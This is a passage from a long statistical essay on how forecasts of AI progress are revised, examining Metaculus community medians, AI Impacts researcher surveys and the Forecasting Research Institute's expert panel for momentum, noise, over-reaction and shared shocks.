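
$$\hat S = 0.88\,S^{0.76}$$

Suppose an expert starts at 30% and reads ten minor stories that all point the same way, each about as informative as a card that justifies 52%. They should take her to 49%, but by this formula she would go to 61%. If she instead saw one major result as informative as a card that justifies 90%, she should go to 79% but would stop at 68%. Months of minor AI news would then move a panel's forecasts too far, and a single major result would move them too little. If the minor stories pointed in both directions, they would mostly make the forecasts swing back and forth.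 Most news about a question set in 2040 is probably weak evidence, even when it makes headlines, because the outcome is so far away.

The prediction about minor news is more secure than the one about major results. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, also expect over-reaction in complex settings, and AI's effect on society is certainly complex. The evidence on major results conflicts. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people given the same information under-reacted when judging the present state but over-reacted when revising forecasts of future outcomes. An expert might thus read too little into a striking result about what AI can do today and too much into it about 2040. People may also ignore very weak news, in which case the theory does not apply.

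An AI panel could check this by calculating excess movement separately for quiet waves and for waves that follow a major result. A single figure for all waves could mislead, as in the Betfair data, where the ratio was close to 1 overall because too much movement early in the games offset too little at the end.

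## Metaculus: momentum, noise and the passing of time

Slow updating makes successive revisions go in the same direction, and noise makes them reverse, so a set of forecasts can contain plenty of both and appear to contain neither. This seems to be true of forecasts on the website Metaculus. Users give the probability of an event or a spread of likely dates for it, and can change their answer until the question closes. Metaculus scores them on accuracy, but they don't bet against one another. Anyone can sign up, so the users are not a panel of experts, though about 1,900 people have answered the site's main question on when general AI will arrive.

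### How the community forecast can create momentum

Metaculus combines its members' answers into a Community Prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The site uses only each person's latest forecast and ranks these from oldest to newest. The forecast in position $k$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{\sqrt{k}}$. With 100 forecasters, the newest forecast gets about 5% of the total weight and the newest 12 together get about half.

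The Community Prediction therefore reacts faster than an ordinary median, but it can still lag. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected such a lag when he saw a wartime forecast fall almost every day. Suppose 100 people put the chance of a military occupation between 60% and 100%, spread evenly, so that the median is 80%. News then shows that the chance is 10%, and three of them a day update their forecasts to 10%. The Community Prediction falls to 76%, 72%, 67% and 60% over the first four days, then to 10% on the fifth. An ordinary median would take 17 days to reach 10%.

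To reduce stale forecasts, Metaculus now withdraws a forecast if its owner hasn't updated or reaffirmed it within 10% of the question's lifetime, unless the owner has chosen a different limit. On a one-year question, the default limit is about five weeks. The main question on general AI runs from August 2020 to December 2199, so its default limit is almost 18 years.

The median can also move when people reaffirm old forecasts. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* describes a button that resubmits a person's old forecast as a new one, which gives it more weight. If mostly people who forecast late dates press it, the median moves later even though no one has changed their mind.

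### A test on a thousand questions

*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* responds to Alexander by testing whether one day's change in the Community Prediction correlated with the next day's, using about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Slow updating should have produced momentum, but in general a forecast that rose one day tended to fall the next.

The author suspected that noise caused the reversal, and some of the most extreme cases did look noisy. Noise should cause less reversal on questions with more forecasts, where one odd answer matters less, and the reversal was weaker there. The questions with the most forecasts even had a slight positive correlation, which the author estimated by eye at roughly 0.1. The author then repeated the analysis over longer intervals, each time using a regression to estimate the correlation for a question with many forecasters. Forecasts showed slight momentum over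 one day, but over two days they showed none and if anything reversed a little.

The author admits to torturing the data to find this momentum, is not completely convinced that it exists, and has little confidence that it applies to any particular question. Even if it exists, a correlation of 0.1 means that yesterday's change explains only about 1% of the variance in today's. This is very weak evidence that the site is slow to update. But it doesn't show that individual members update quickly, because noise can hide a good deal of momentum.

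### How much momentum noise can hide

Suppose a forecaster's true revisions have variance $s^2$ and are unrelated to one another, and each answer she gives contains an independent error with variance $v$. As in the test for excess movement, each error enters two successive revisions with opposite signs. A measured revision therefore has variance $s^2 + 2v$, two successive ones have covariance $-v$, and their correlation is

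$$-\frac{v}{s^2+2v}$$

If $s^2$ and $v$ are equal, the correlation is −1/3. If the forecaster never changes her mind and all the movement is noise, it is −1/2.

The same formula works for a community forecast, where much of the noise probably comes from which forecasters take part. With only ten forecasters, the newest has about 20% of the weight. One newcomer with unusual views can shift the median, and the next few newcomers shift it back.

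Now suppose the true revisions have a correlation of $r$. The measured correlation becomes

$$\frac{r\,s^2 - v}{s^2 + 2v}$$

which is zero when $v = r\,s^2$. Substantial momentum of 0.3 would thus disappear completely if the typical error were about 55% as large as the typical true revision. If the two were the same size, the measured correlation would be −0.23, and a researcher might well diagnose over-reaction in a forecaster who is too slow. The 0.1 on Metaculus's largest questions could also be too low. If the variance of the noise there is a tenth of that of the true revisions, the real figure is 0.22.

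Measuring revisions over longer intervals reduces the problem. If true revisions are uncorrelated with each other, their variance grows with the length of the interval, while noise still enters only at the start and end. If $s^2$ equals $v$ for daily revisions, the correlation shrinks from −0.33 for daily revisions to −0.03 for monthly ones. Errors that are independent from day to day therefore can't explain why the momentum on the large questions vanished over two days. Errors that last a day or two might explain it, and an outlying forecast keeps its influence until newer ones outweigh it.

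### Drift while nothing happens

A reader of the Metaculus analysis pointed out that a forecast can fall every day even when forecasters are not slow to update. Suppose someone rolls a ten-sided die once a day, and the question is whether a zero will come up within ten days. At the start the chance is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. As long as no zero appears, the correct forecast falls each day, to 61%, 57%, 52%, 47%, 41%, 34%, 27%, 19%, 10% and finally 0%.

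Every step is rational, just as it was for the politician who kept avoiding gaffes. But someone who saw only this series would think it had strong momentum. Across many such dice, the jumps to 100% would balance the declines. A researcher who tests only questions that are still open leaves out the jumps, and questions about the arrival of general AI are still open because it hasn't arrived.

When the question asks for a date, the same process pushes the answer later. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 thinks general AI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 onwards, if it hasn't already arrived. Her median date is 2033 and her mean date is 2036. If 2027 passes without general AI, these dates become 2034 and 2037. She could have foreseen in 2026 that both dates would probably move a year later, but the 10% chance of arrival in 2027 offsets the likely one-year delay in the mean.

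Few people think the chance is the same every year, but the expected slip is easy to work out for any distribution. Let $q$ be the probability that she gave to dates that have now passed. If she has learned nothing except that the event hasn't happened, she divides the remaining probabilities by $1-q$. Her new median is then the date by which her old distribution reached a probability of

$$q + \frac{1-q}{2} = \frac{1+q}{2}$$

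If a quarter of her probability has passed, for example, her median moves to what used to be her 62.5th percentile.

For a while, the median on an easier Metaculus question moved later about as fast as time passed. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) asks for a system that can, among other things, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge. On 21 December 2024, the median was 11 December 2026. On 30 October 2025, it was 17 October 2027. The median had moved 310 days later in 313 days, so the event stayed just under two years away.

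The passing of time can't explain other movements in this question's median. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in 2023 that the median had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. Between October 2025 and October 2026 it moved earlier again, by about six weeks, even though a year had passed without the event.

### The date of general AI, 2020 to 2026

The main question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has stricter conditions. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, answer questions on many academic subjects and solve programming problems. When the question opened in August 2020, the median forecast was around fifty years away.

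The question's wording has changed. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* quotes an earlier version that required at least 75% accuracy in every academic subject and an average of 90%. By March 2026 only the average was required, according to a copy of the page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. Dropping a condition makes the criteria easier to meet, so it could have moved the median date earlier without any news about AI.

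These are some of the medians since late 2024. The September 2026 median comes from a reader's comment on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress.

| Date | Median | Middle half of the distribution | Forecasters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 | 1,437 | Metaculus |
| 22 February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 1,499 | Metaculus |
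| 9 August 2025 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 | 1,741 | Metaculus |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | – | about 1,800 | Longterm Wiki |
| 4 September 2026 | February 2033 | – | – | AI Futures Project |
| 26 October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | about 1,900 | Metaculus |

Between February 2025 and October 2026, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved seven months later, much less than the passing of time alone would imply. In February 2025 forecasters had given a 25% chance to arrival by 10 October 2026, and that date passed without it. If they had learned nothing else, their median should have moved to the old 62.5th percentile, which a smooth curve through the published quartiles puts at around 2033. The actual median was more than two years earlier. If the same people had been answering the same question, other news in those twenty months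 must have made them expect general AI sooner.

The passing of time accounts for less of the median's jump from April 2030 to July 2032 between February and August 2025, about nine of the 27 months by the same method. Forecasters may have become more pessimistic about AI progress, but the group of forecasters also changed. In those months 242 people joined, so at least 242 of the 1,741 forecasts in August were less than six months old. The weighting rule gives the newest 242 forecasts about 95% of the weight. Even in the two months before February, when the median moved 21 months earlier, 62 people joined, and the newest 62 forecasts had more than half of the weight. Some of the new forecasts came from existing members who had changed their minds, but the published medians don't show how many.

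Forecasts on related questions may also fail to match partly because different people answer them. In October 2026 the median dates for weakly general and general AI were 38 months apart, while the median answer to a question about the gap was 28 months. Only 357 people had answered that question. Each forecaster could still have been consistent, because the median of a difference need not equal the difference between two medians.

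The six medians in the table give five revisions and four pairs of successive revisions, far too few for the autocorrelation test, which needs about 85 pairs to detect a correlation of 0.3 reliably. Median dates can also drift predictably even when every forecaster is rational. A better test would use the individual forecasts. Each member enters a probability distribution over dates, so a researcher with access to these could calculate the probability each person gave to arrival before 2035 and track how it changed among people who answered more than once.

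This would show whether members revise efficiently, but only on one question, where the same news reaches everyone. It would show little about slow social change, because the question is about what a single system can demonstrate. A ministry could hand most of its casework to AI years before or after any such system assembles a model car.

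## Surveys of AI researchers since 2016: a thirteen-year shift in one year

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asks researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues when machines will be able to do various things. Metaculus, by contrast, lets anyone answer its questions. AI Impacts has run its survey four times. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

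In 2016, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the next one, about fourteen months later.

### From three answers to one date

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked about two versions of human-level AI. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" means that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions include an instruction to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so respondents were not forecasting when employers would replace workers with machines.

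Half of the respondents, chosen at random, estimated how many years it would take for the chance that the milestone had arrived to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years (10, 20 and 50 for full automation). The researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, to each person's three answers and averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. If one curve gives 80% by 2050 and another gives 20%, the average for 2050 is 50%. The published date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

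A curve with two adjustable numbers can't generally pass through three points, so a fitted curve can differ from the respondent's answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. More flexible curves hardly changed the combined forecast, and the method of combining the answers matters more. Averaging the years themselves gives a useless result because a few people give enormous numbers. When respondents were asked when full automation would have a 50% chance, their mean answer was about 784,000 years and their median was 70.

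Averaging probabilities avoids this, but the published 50% year is still a median date, so it can drift predictably even if every respondent is rational.

### Different people each time

The surveys are a repeated cross-section, with the same questions put to a new sample each time, so they can't show how much any individual revised a forecast. Even a researcher who answered in both 2022 and 2023 would usually have given no comparable answers about specific tasks. In 2023 each respondent saw only four of the 39 task questions. If the 2022 survey worked similarly, only about a third of repeat respondents saw even one of the same tasks both times, and half of those would have switched between giving years and giving probabilities.

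This rules out testing individual forecasts for momentum and excess movement. Only the averages can be compared, and the difference between them mixes changes of mind with changes in who answered. If half of a survey's respondents are newcomers who say 70%, and the rest still say 50%, the average rises from 50% to 60% without anyone changing their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by surveying the same people again.

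Changes in who responded are most likely to affect comparisons with 2016. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their main area of AI for five years, so at least half had not yet entered that area when the 2016 survey took place.

### The same shift in years and in probabilities

These are the main changes between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, with the remaining wait counted from 2023 in both cases:

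| Forecast | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Wait before | Wait after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2029 | 2027 | 6 years | 4 years | 33% |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2060 | 2047 | 37 years | 24 years | 35% |
| Full automation of labour, 50% chance | 2164 | 2116 | 141 years | 93 years | 34% |

Forecasts for the 32 specific tasks that appeared in both surveys moved much less. Their 50% dates came 1.0 year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 moving later.

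The shifts in distant dates look smaller when expressed as probabilities. Adamczewski's reconstruction of the 2023 forecast gives a 20% chance of machines doing every task by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2110. A smooth curve through these points and the 50% point gives a chance of about 60% by 2060. The 2022 forecast gave 50% by that year, so the thirteen-year shift is a rise of about ten percentage points. For full automation, the same method gives a chance of about 56% by 2164, up from 50%, so the 48-year shift is a rise of about six points.

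Stating the change in years exaggerates it, because the average probability curve is nearly flat that far into the future. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of respondents who put the chance of full automation near zero and another who put it near 100%. The average of two such groups can stay close to 50% for many decades, so the date when it reaches 50% will move a long way if a few people switch groups.

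A ten-point rise is still too large to be an accident of sampling. Asked about 40 years ahead, the middle 70% of respondents gave chances from 10% to 95%, which suggests a standard deviation of very roughly 38 points. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about every task. If the same share of respondents answered it in 2022, that makes about 455. The standard error of the difference is then

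$$38\sqrt{\frac{1}{1714}+\frac{1}{455}} \approx 2.0 \text{ points}$$

and the rise is about five times as large.

### New members and different questions

The 2023 survey had a larger sample than the 2022 survey, but it also drew on a broader population, which could have changed the results. In 2022 AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. Grace and colleagues checked for this and found no notable effect of the added venues on opinion.

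Another comparison gives a rough limit on how much a change in who responded could move the forecast. Respondents who studied as undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. If their share of the sample had risen by 20 percentage points, the combined date would have moved by about two years. Even a change from a sample with none of these respondents to one made up entirely of them would explain only about 11 of the 13 years. Respondents could differ more by some unmeasured trait, but that difference would have to be very large to account for most of the shift.

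People who volunteer because a topic worries them can answer very differently from AI researchers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The audience's median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, while the AI researchers' median in 2023 was 5%. Self-selection may not explain the whole gap, because the wording and answer format differed slightly and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

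AI Impacts tries to limit self-selection. According to its *FAQ*, in 2023 it wrote to around 20,000 authors individually, described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and paid people to take part. About 15% responded. If a certain kind of person is always more likely to respond, the level of the forecast will be wrong in every survey, but the change between surveys may still be accurate unless the mix of respondents changes.

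Question wording can affect forecasts more than who is surveyed. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put the 50% date for every task 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. An organiser who had used only the second format in 2022 and only the first in 2023 could have reported a 17-year shift even if opinions had not changed.

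AI Impacts used both formats in each survey and weighted them equally, so this framing effect should largely cancel between surveys. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. One distortion remains, because "40 years from now" meant 2062 in the 2022 survey and 2063 in the 2023 survey. A respondent who answers 50% out of habit each time will seem to have moved the date a year later, which would make the shift towards earlier dates look slightly too small.

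The gap between 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation is harder to explain, because an occupation seems to consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Respondents may think of physical work only when a question mentions occupations, or they may answer about adoption despite the instructions. The full-automation question also comes after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may make automation seem further off.

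The blogger thezvi argues more bluntly in *AI Impacts Survey* that respondents had not thought very hard about these dates. Together, their answers imply that machines will do everything better than people, including AI research, several generations before every job can be automated. If he is right, a change of mood might easily shift the researchers' more distant dates.

### Evidence and publicity arrived together

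Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Google released Bard, and Anthropic released its first Claude models. Researchers who had not expected such capable systems so soon had good reason to revise their forecasts. Most respondents in 2023 also said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it than in the first.

AI also became much more prominent in the news during the same months. A respondent who sees AI on every front page may feel that everything is speeding up, even if the coverage contained nothing she didn't already know from her work.

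The survey's question about extremely bad outcomes helps to separate the effect of media coverage from that of new technical evidence. In 2023 many prominent people signed two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI, one of them about the risk of extinction. The letters drew much attention to the subject but offered little new technical evidence. If coverage alone could easily move AI researchers, their estimates of this risk should have risen sharply. AI Impacts reports that the median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both 2016 and 2023.

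This is evidence against a general susceptibility to headlines, but not strong evidence. Many respondents choose round numbers such as 5%, so quite a few can raise their estimates without moving the median. Publicity about a danger may also affect people differently from publicity about an impressive product they can try.

The survey asks how much thought respondents have previously given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which makes a sharper test possible. Publicity should mostly change the forecasts of people who had barely thought about the subject, while a surprising technical result should also change the forecasts of those who had thought about it a great deal. An analyst could compare the 2022 and 2023 forecast dates within each group, although the events of 2023 will have led some people to think more about AI and so change groups, which would blur the comparison.

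### Did distant dates move in proportion?

The forecast date for AI to do every task moved by thirteen years, while the dates for specific tasks moved by one year. Whether this difference is suspicious depends on what the researchers learned.

If researchers learned only that AI was a year ahead of schedule, they should move every forecast date one year earlier, but if they learned that progress was faster than they had thought, they should move distant dates more than near ones. Suppose a milestone requires progress $D$ and progress continues at a steady pace $g$. The wait is $D/g$, so a faster pace shortens every wait by the same percentage. Cutting the wait from 37 years to 24 requires a pace 54% faster.

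A smaller change is enough if the researchers expect progress to slow down. If the pace falls at a rate $\delta$ a year, total progress after $t$ years is

$$\frac{g}{\delta}\left(1-e^{-\delta t}\right)$$

which never exceeds $g/\delta$. A milestone near that ceiling takes very long to reach, and raising $g$ slightly brings it much closer. With $\delta$ at 5%, an initial pace 21% faster than before would cut the wait from 37 years to 24. The table shows what each lesson would do to milestones at three distances:

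| What the researchers learned | 5 years away | 37 years away | 141 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is one year ahead of schedule | 4 | 36 | 140 |
| Steady progress is 54% faster | 3.2 | 24 | 91 |
| Slowing progress is 21% faster | 4.1 | 24 | 35 |

In the last row, a task five years away moves by about one year, while a milestone 37 years away moves by thirteen. A modest change in a growth rate could therefore justify the suspicious-looking gap. But the same change would also have brought full automation to within 35 years, and the researchers forecast 93 years.

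Steady progress at a faster pace fits the three distant forecasts much better. The remaining wait fell by about a third in all three, although rounding makes the figure for the 10% date very uncertain (a fall from 6 years to 4 could be anything from about 18% to 46%). But the specific tasks moved less than they should have if the pace had increased this much, since a task five years away would have come almost two years closer.

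The forecasts for individual tasks may have moved little for a harmless reason. AI Impacts kept all the tasks from 2016 in the survey, whether or not AI had already done them. A date close to the present has little room to move earlier, and if respondents think the task has not yet been done, the fourteen months between surveys push the date later. Such tasks pull the average shift towards zero. Each task also had only about 250 answers in 2023, so some of the 11 that moved later may have done so by chance.

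Proportional movement makes it less likely that respondents picked new distant dates on a whim. Mood could still explain it, since someone who merely feels that AI is moving 50% faster will also take a third off every wait. Comparing different kinds of task would help distinguish mood from evidence. Chatbots that write well are direct evidence about writing songs and code, but only weak evidence about folding laundry. A change in mood would tend to bring all of these dates closer, while new evidence from chatbots would mainly affect the dates for songs and code.

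### Did the shift reverse?

Excitement fades, so a shift caused by excitement should partly reverse in the next survey. Suppose the average chance given for 2060 rose ten points to 60%, and six of those points came from excitement that is gone a year later. The average should then fall to about 54%. If the whole rise reflected evidence, there is no reason to expect a fall.

Forecast dates must first be adjusted for the passing of time, as on Metaculus. If the 2023 respondents gave a 3% chance that the AI they were forecasting would arrive before the December 2024 survey, and it didn't, their 50% date should move about a year later even without other news. A return to about 2060 in the 2024 survey would therefore be a sign of fading excitement, but a 50% date of 2048 would not.

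AI Impacts published the 2024 results in September 2026, with a headline that describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". This suggests that the forecasts did not return to the dates given in 2022. Even so, excitement about AI could still have influenced the 2023 responses, because AI was still prominent in the news in December 2024 and the excitement may have lasted.

The 32 repeated tasks offer a better test than any single date because an analyst can check whether the task forecasts that moved most in 2023 moved back most in 2024. Sampling error in the 2023 answers would produce some reversal by itself. An analyst can keep the sampling errors in the two shifts unrelated by splitting the 2023 respondents at random, then using one half to measure the 2023 shift and the other half to measure the 2024 shift.

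### Unsolved problems in mathematics

On one question, AI progress has already outpaced the researchers' forecast. In 2023 AI Impacts asked when AI would be able to solve long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The combined forecast reached 50% after 27 years, in about 2050. For proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, it reached 50% after 22 years.

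Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in the December 2024 survey the median estimate for the unsolved problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

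The researchers' apparent move to a forecast four years later, from 2050 to 2054, just before the breakthrough may reflect a difference in how the two surveys were summarised. The 2050 figure is the year in which the average of the fitted curves reaches 50%, while Todd gives a median estimate without saying how it was calculated. The two summaries can differ even for the same answers. If three people put the chance by 2050 at 95%, 45% and 20%, their mean is 53% and their median is 45%, so only the mean has passed 50%. With answers of 60%, 55% and 5%, only the median has. The passing of time would also account for perhaps a year of the difference. Until both surveys are summarised in the same way, the difference is not good evidence that researchers revised their forecasts.

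With either figure, the milestone came more than two decades before the date by which the researchers gave it a 50% chance of happening. The survey's definition makes the forecast look slightly worse, because it counts a task as feasible once a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to. By that definition, the problem may have been feasible in late 2025.

A 50% date alone doesn't show how surprised the researchers should be. If their forecast for mathematics had the same shape as their forecast for every task, it implied about a 6% chance of success by September 2026. A survey with 39 such questions should produce a few events that unlikely. Some experts were also less doubtful. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less.

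Still, this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ChatGPT had made AI researchers overexcited. Overexcited people would tend to give dates that are too early, but the researchers who answered a year after ChatGPT's release gave dates for mathematics that were far too late. Either the evidence they had by then justified a larger revision than most of them made, or few of them knew how to interpret it.

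## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: what two answers from the same people can show

Unlike AI Impacts, the Forecasting Research Institute has followed the same people since its survey began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the panel works. In its first three waves, 339 experts took part: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

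Panellists receive five or six questions roughly once a month, and the institute plans to continue for at least three years. It pays experts $2,000 for a full year and gives prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing, and experts' explanations averaged 92 words.

Panellists answer alone because debate in an earlier tournament had generally failed to settle disagreements. However, the institute publishes the results of each wave, so panellists may know how the others answered by the time it repeats a question.

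### The first repeated question

In the first wave, panellists forecast how large AI's net impact on society would be by the end of 2040. They gave a probability for each level from 5 to 10 on a roughly logarithmic scale from Nate Silver's book *On the Edge*. Level 5 is an invention that matters only in its own category, such as a leading brand of windscreen wipers. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

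A person's expected level is the average of these levels, weighted by her probabilities. Someone who gives 30% to level 7, 40% to level 8 and 30% to level 9 has an expected level of 8.0. Because this is an expected value, a rational panellist's revisions to it should have no predictable direction.

The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It then compared the answers of its matched panel, the people who had answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters:

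| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The experts' average would have risen by this much if each had moved 10 percentage points of probability from level 7 to level 9. Many individuals moved much further than the average, in both directions. Between their first and second answers, 15% rose by more than one level, 11% fell by more than one, and 74% stayed within one level.

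The matched comparison leaves out the people who quit. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and those who stayed may follow AI more closely than those who left.

The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%, while the average rose by 0.20. The change in the share can exaggerate how much experts revised their forecasts, because a tiny revision can change which level is most likely. A panellist who goes from 36% on level 7 and 35% on level 8 to 35% on level 7 and 36% on level 8 raises her expected level by only 0.01.

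### What one revision per person permits

With one revision per person, a researcher can test whether the average revision differs from zero. The institute's post gives no standard errors, but the shares above allow a rough estimate. If the revisions followed a bell curve, 15% above one level and 11% below minus one would imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. Suppose that all 60 superforecasters were among the 264. The combined average then rose by about 0.24, with a standard error of

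$$\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{264}} \approx 0.055$$

The overall rise is more than four standard errors from zero, and the experts' and superforecasters' separate rises are each a little over three. Independent mistakes by individual panellists would be very unlikely to produce these results.

Large revisions may have contributed little to the rise. About 40 people raised their answers by more than one level and about 29 lowered them by more than one, a split at least as uneven as chance would produce about one time in five. If the people in both groups moved by 1.5 levels on average, together they added 0.06 to the combined average. The rest of the rise would then have to come from small upward revisions by the other three-quarters of the panel. A few very large upward revisions could also explain it, and a histogram of the revisions would show which explanation is right.

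Comparing groups cancels out the effect of news that moves every group equally. The superforecasters' forecasts rose by 0.19 more than the experts' did, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.13, so it could be due to chance. If the difference is real, it may be because the superforecasters had expected less from AI and were more surprised by what happened. But the public had expected even less, and its forecasts hardly moved, perhaps because its members see less news about AI.

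The superforecasters may also have moved towards the experts' published answers. Such herding is a less convincing explanation for the experts' rise. If every expert had moved the same fraction of the way towards level 8, their average could not have passed 8.00, but it reached 8.06.

A single revision is enough to check whether forecasts move too much. Panellists give a probability for every level, so a researcher can calculate the variance of each panellist's forecast and compare the average fall in variance with the average squared revision. The two should match if the panellists are rational.

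Because 26% of the panel moved by more than one level, the average squared revision is greater than 0.26. Under the bell curve, it would be about 0.87. In the 2026 wave, experts on average gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, leaving 30% for the three lower levels. The variance of that average distribution is roughly 1.3. An individual's own variance is typically smaller, because the average distribution also includes disagreement between experts.

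If rational panellists kept revising by even the minimum of 0.26 every nine months, they would use up a variance of 1.3 in less than four years, long before 2040. So either the panellists are quickly becoming more certain, or much of the movement is noise or over-reaction. The institute could find out which by calculating how far each panellist's variance fell between the two waves.

The published results contain only one revision per person for this forecast, so they can't be used to test for momentum, which requires at least two.

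### Regression to the mean

A researcher might also ask whether the people who started lowest rose the most. With $F_i$ for panellist $i$'s first answer and $R_i$ for her revision, the regression is

$$R_i = a + b\,F_i + u_i$$

Reporting noise produces a negative slope $b$ even if nobody changes their mind, so a negative $b$ does not by itself show that low expectations caught up with reality or that the panel converged. Suppose a panellist believes 8.0 but hurries through the first survey and gives answers that average 9.0. Next time her average will probably be closer to 8.0, and she will seem to have become less impressed by AI.

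This is regression to the mean. Unusually high answers are partly high by accident, so the same people's next answers tend to be lower, and the reverse is true of unusually low answers. If beliefs vary across the panel with variance $\tau^2$, each answer contains an independent error with variance $v$, and no belief changes, the slope is

$$b = -\frac{v}{\tau^2 + v}$$

For example, suppose beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.9 levels and errors have a standard deviation of 0.45. The slope is then −0.2. A panellist who started one level below the average would seem to rise by 0.2, as much as the experts' actual average rise, and one who started a level above it would seem to fall by the same amount.

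The average revision is not affected, because the errors largely cancel. Regression to the mean also can't explain why the superforecasters as a group gained on the experts, because an average of some 60 people's answers contains little accidental error.

The spread of answers helps to tell real convergence from noise. Real convergence narrows the spread. If beliefs stay the same and the errors are equally large in both waves, the spread doesn't change, even though individuals appear to move towards the middle.

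Another check is to sort panellists by their answer to a different question. The first wave also asked how well AI would do on a mathematics benchmark by the end of 2030, and a random error in that answer would not normally affect the answer about society. If panellists who expected slow progress in mathematics later raised their estimates of AI's social impact more than others did, independent errors could not explain the difference. It could still be explained by a bad mood that lowered all of a person's answers in the first wave.

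### When 264 people count as five

The standard errors above treat each panellist's revision as separate evidence. But panellists read much of the same news, so one piece of news can move many of them at once (a common shock). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, between the two waves, AI did better on benchmarks than most panellists had predicted. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that, in the wave after the repeated question, panellists who expected early government restrictions on AI releases often cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model.

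The survey may add to the problem because it gives everyone the same background information and past figures, which Murphy and colleagues acknowledge can make forecasts correlated.

Suppose that each of $n$ revisions has variance $\sigma^2$ and that any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big]$$

An average of independent revisions would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. The panel is therefore worth only

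$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent people. (The similar formula for momentum tests uses the square of the correlation, because those tests multiply revisions together.) With 264 people and a correlation of 0.2, the answer is 264/53.6, or about five. Recruiting more people hardly helps:

| Correlation between panellists' revisions | Effective number, 264 people | Effective number, 1,000 people |
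|---|---|---|
| 0 | 264 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 73 | 91 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, and two waves of one question aren't enough to estimate the true value. A shock that raises everybody's answer by the same amount does not change how much their revisions differ, so the standard deviation of 0.9 measures only the individual part of the revisions. Estimating the shared part requires several waves, or many unrelated questions, to see how much the panel's average moves each time.

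If the correlation were 0.2, shared news would typically move the average by about 0.45 levels in nine months. An entirely rational panel's average would then rise or fall by at least 0.24, the size of the observed rise, in about six out of ten such periods.

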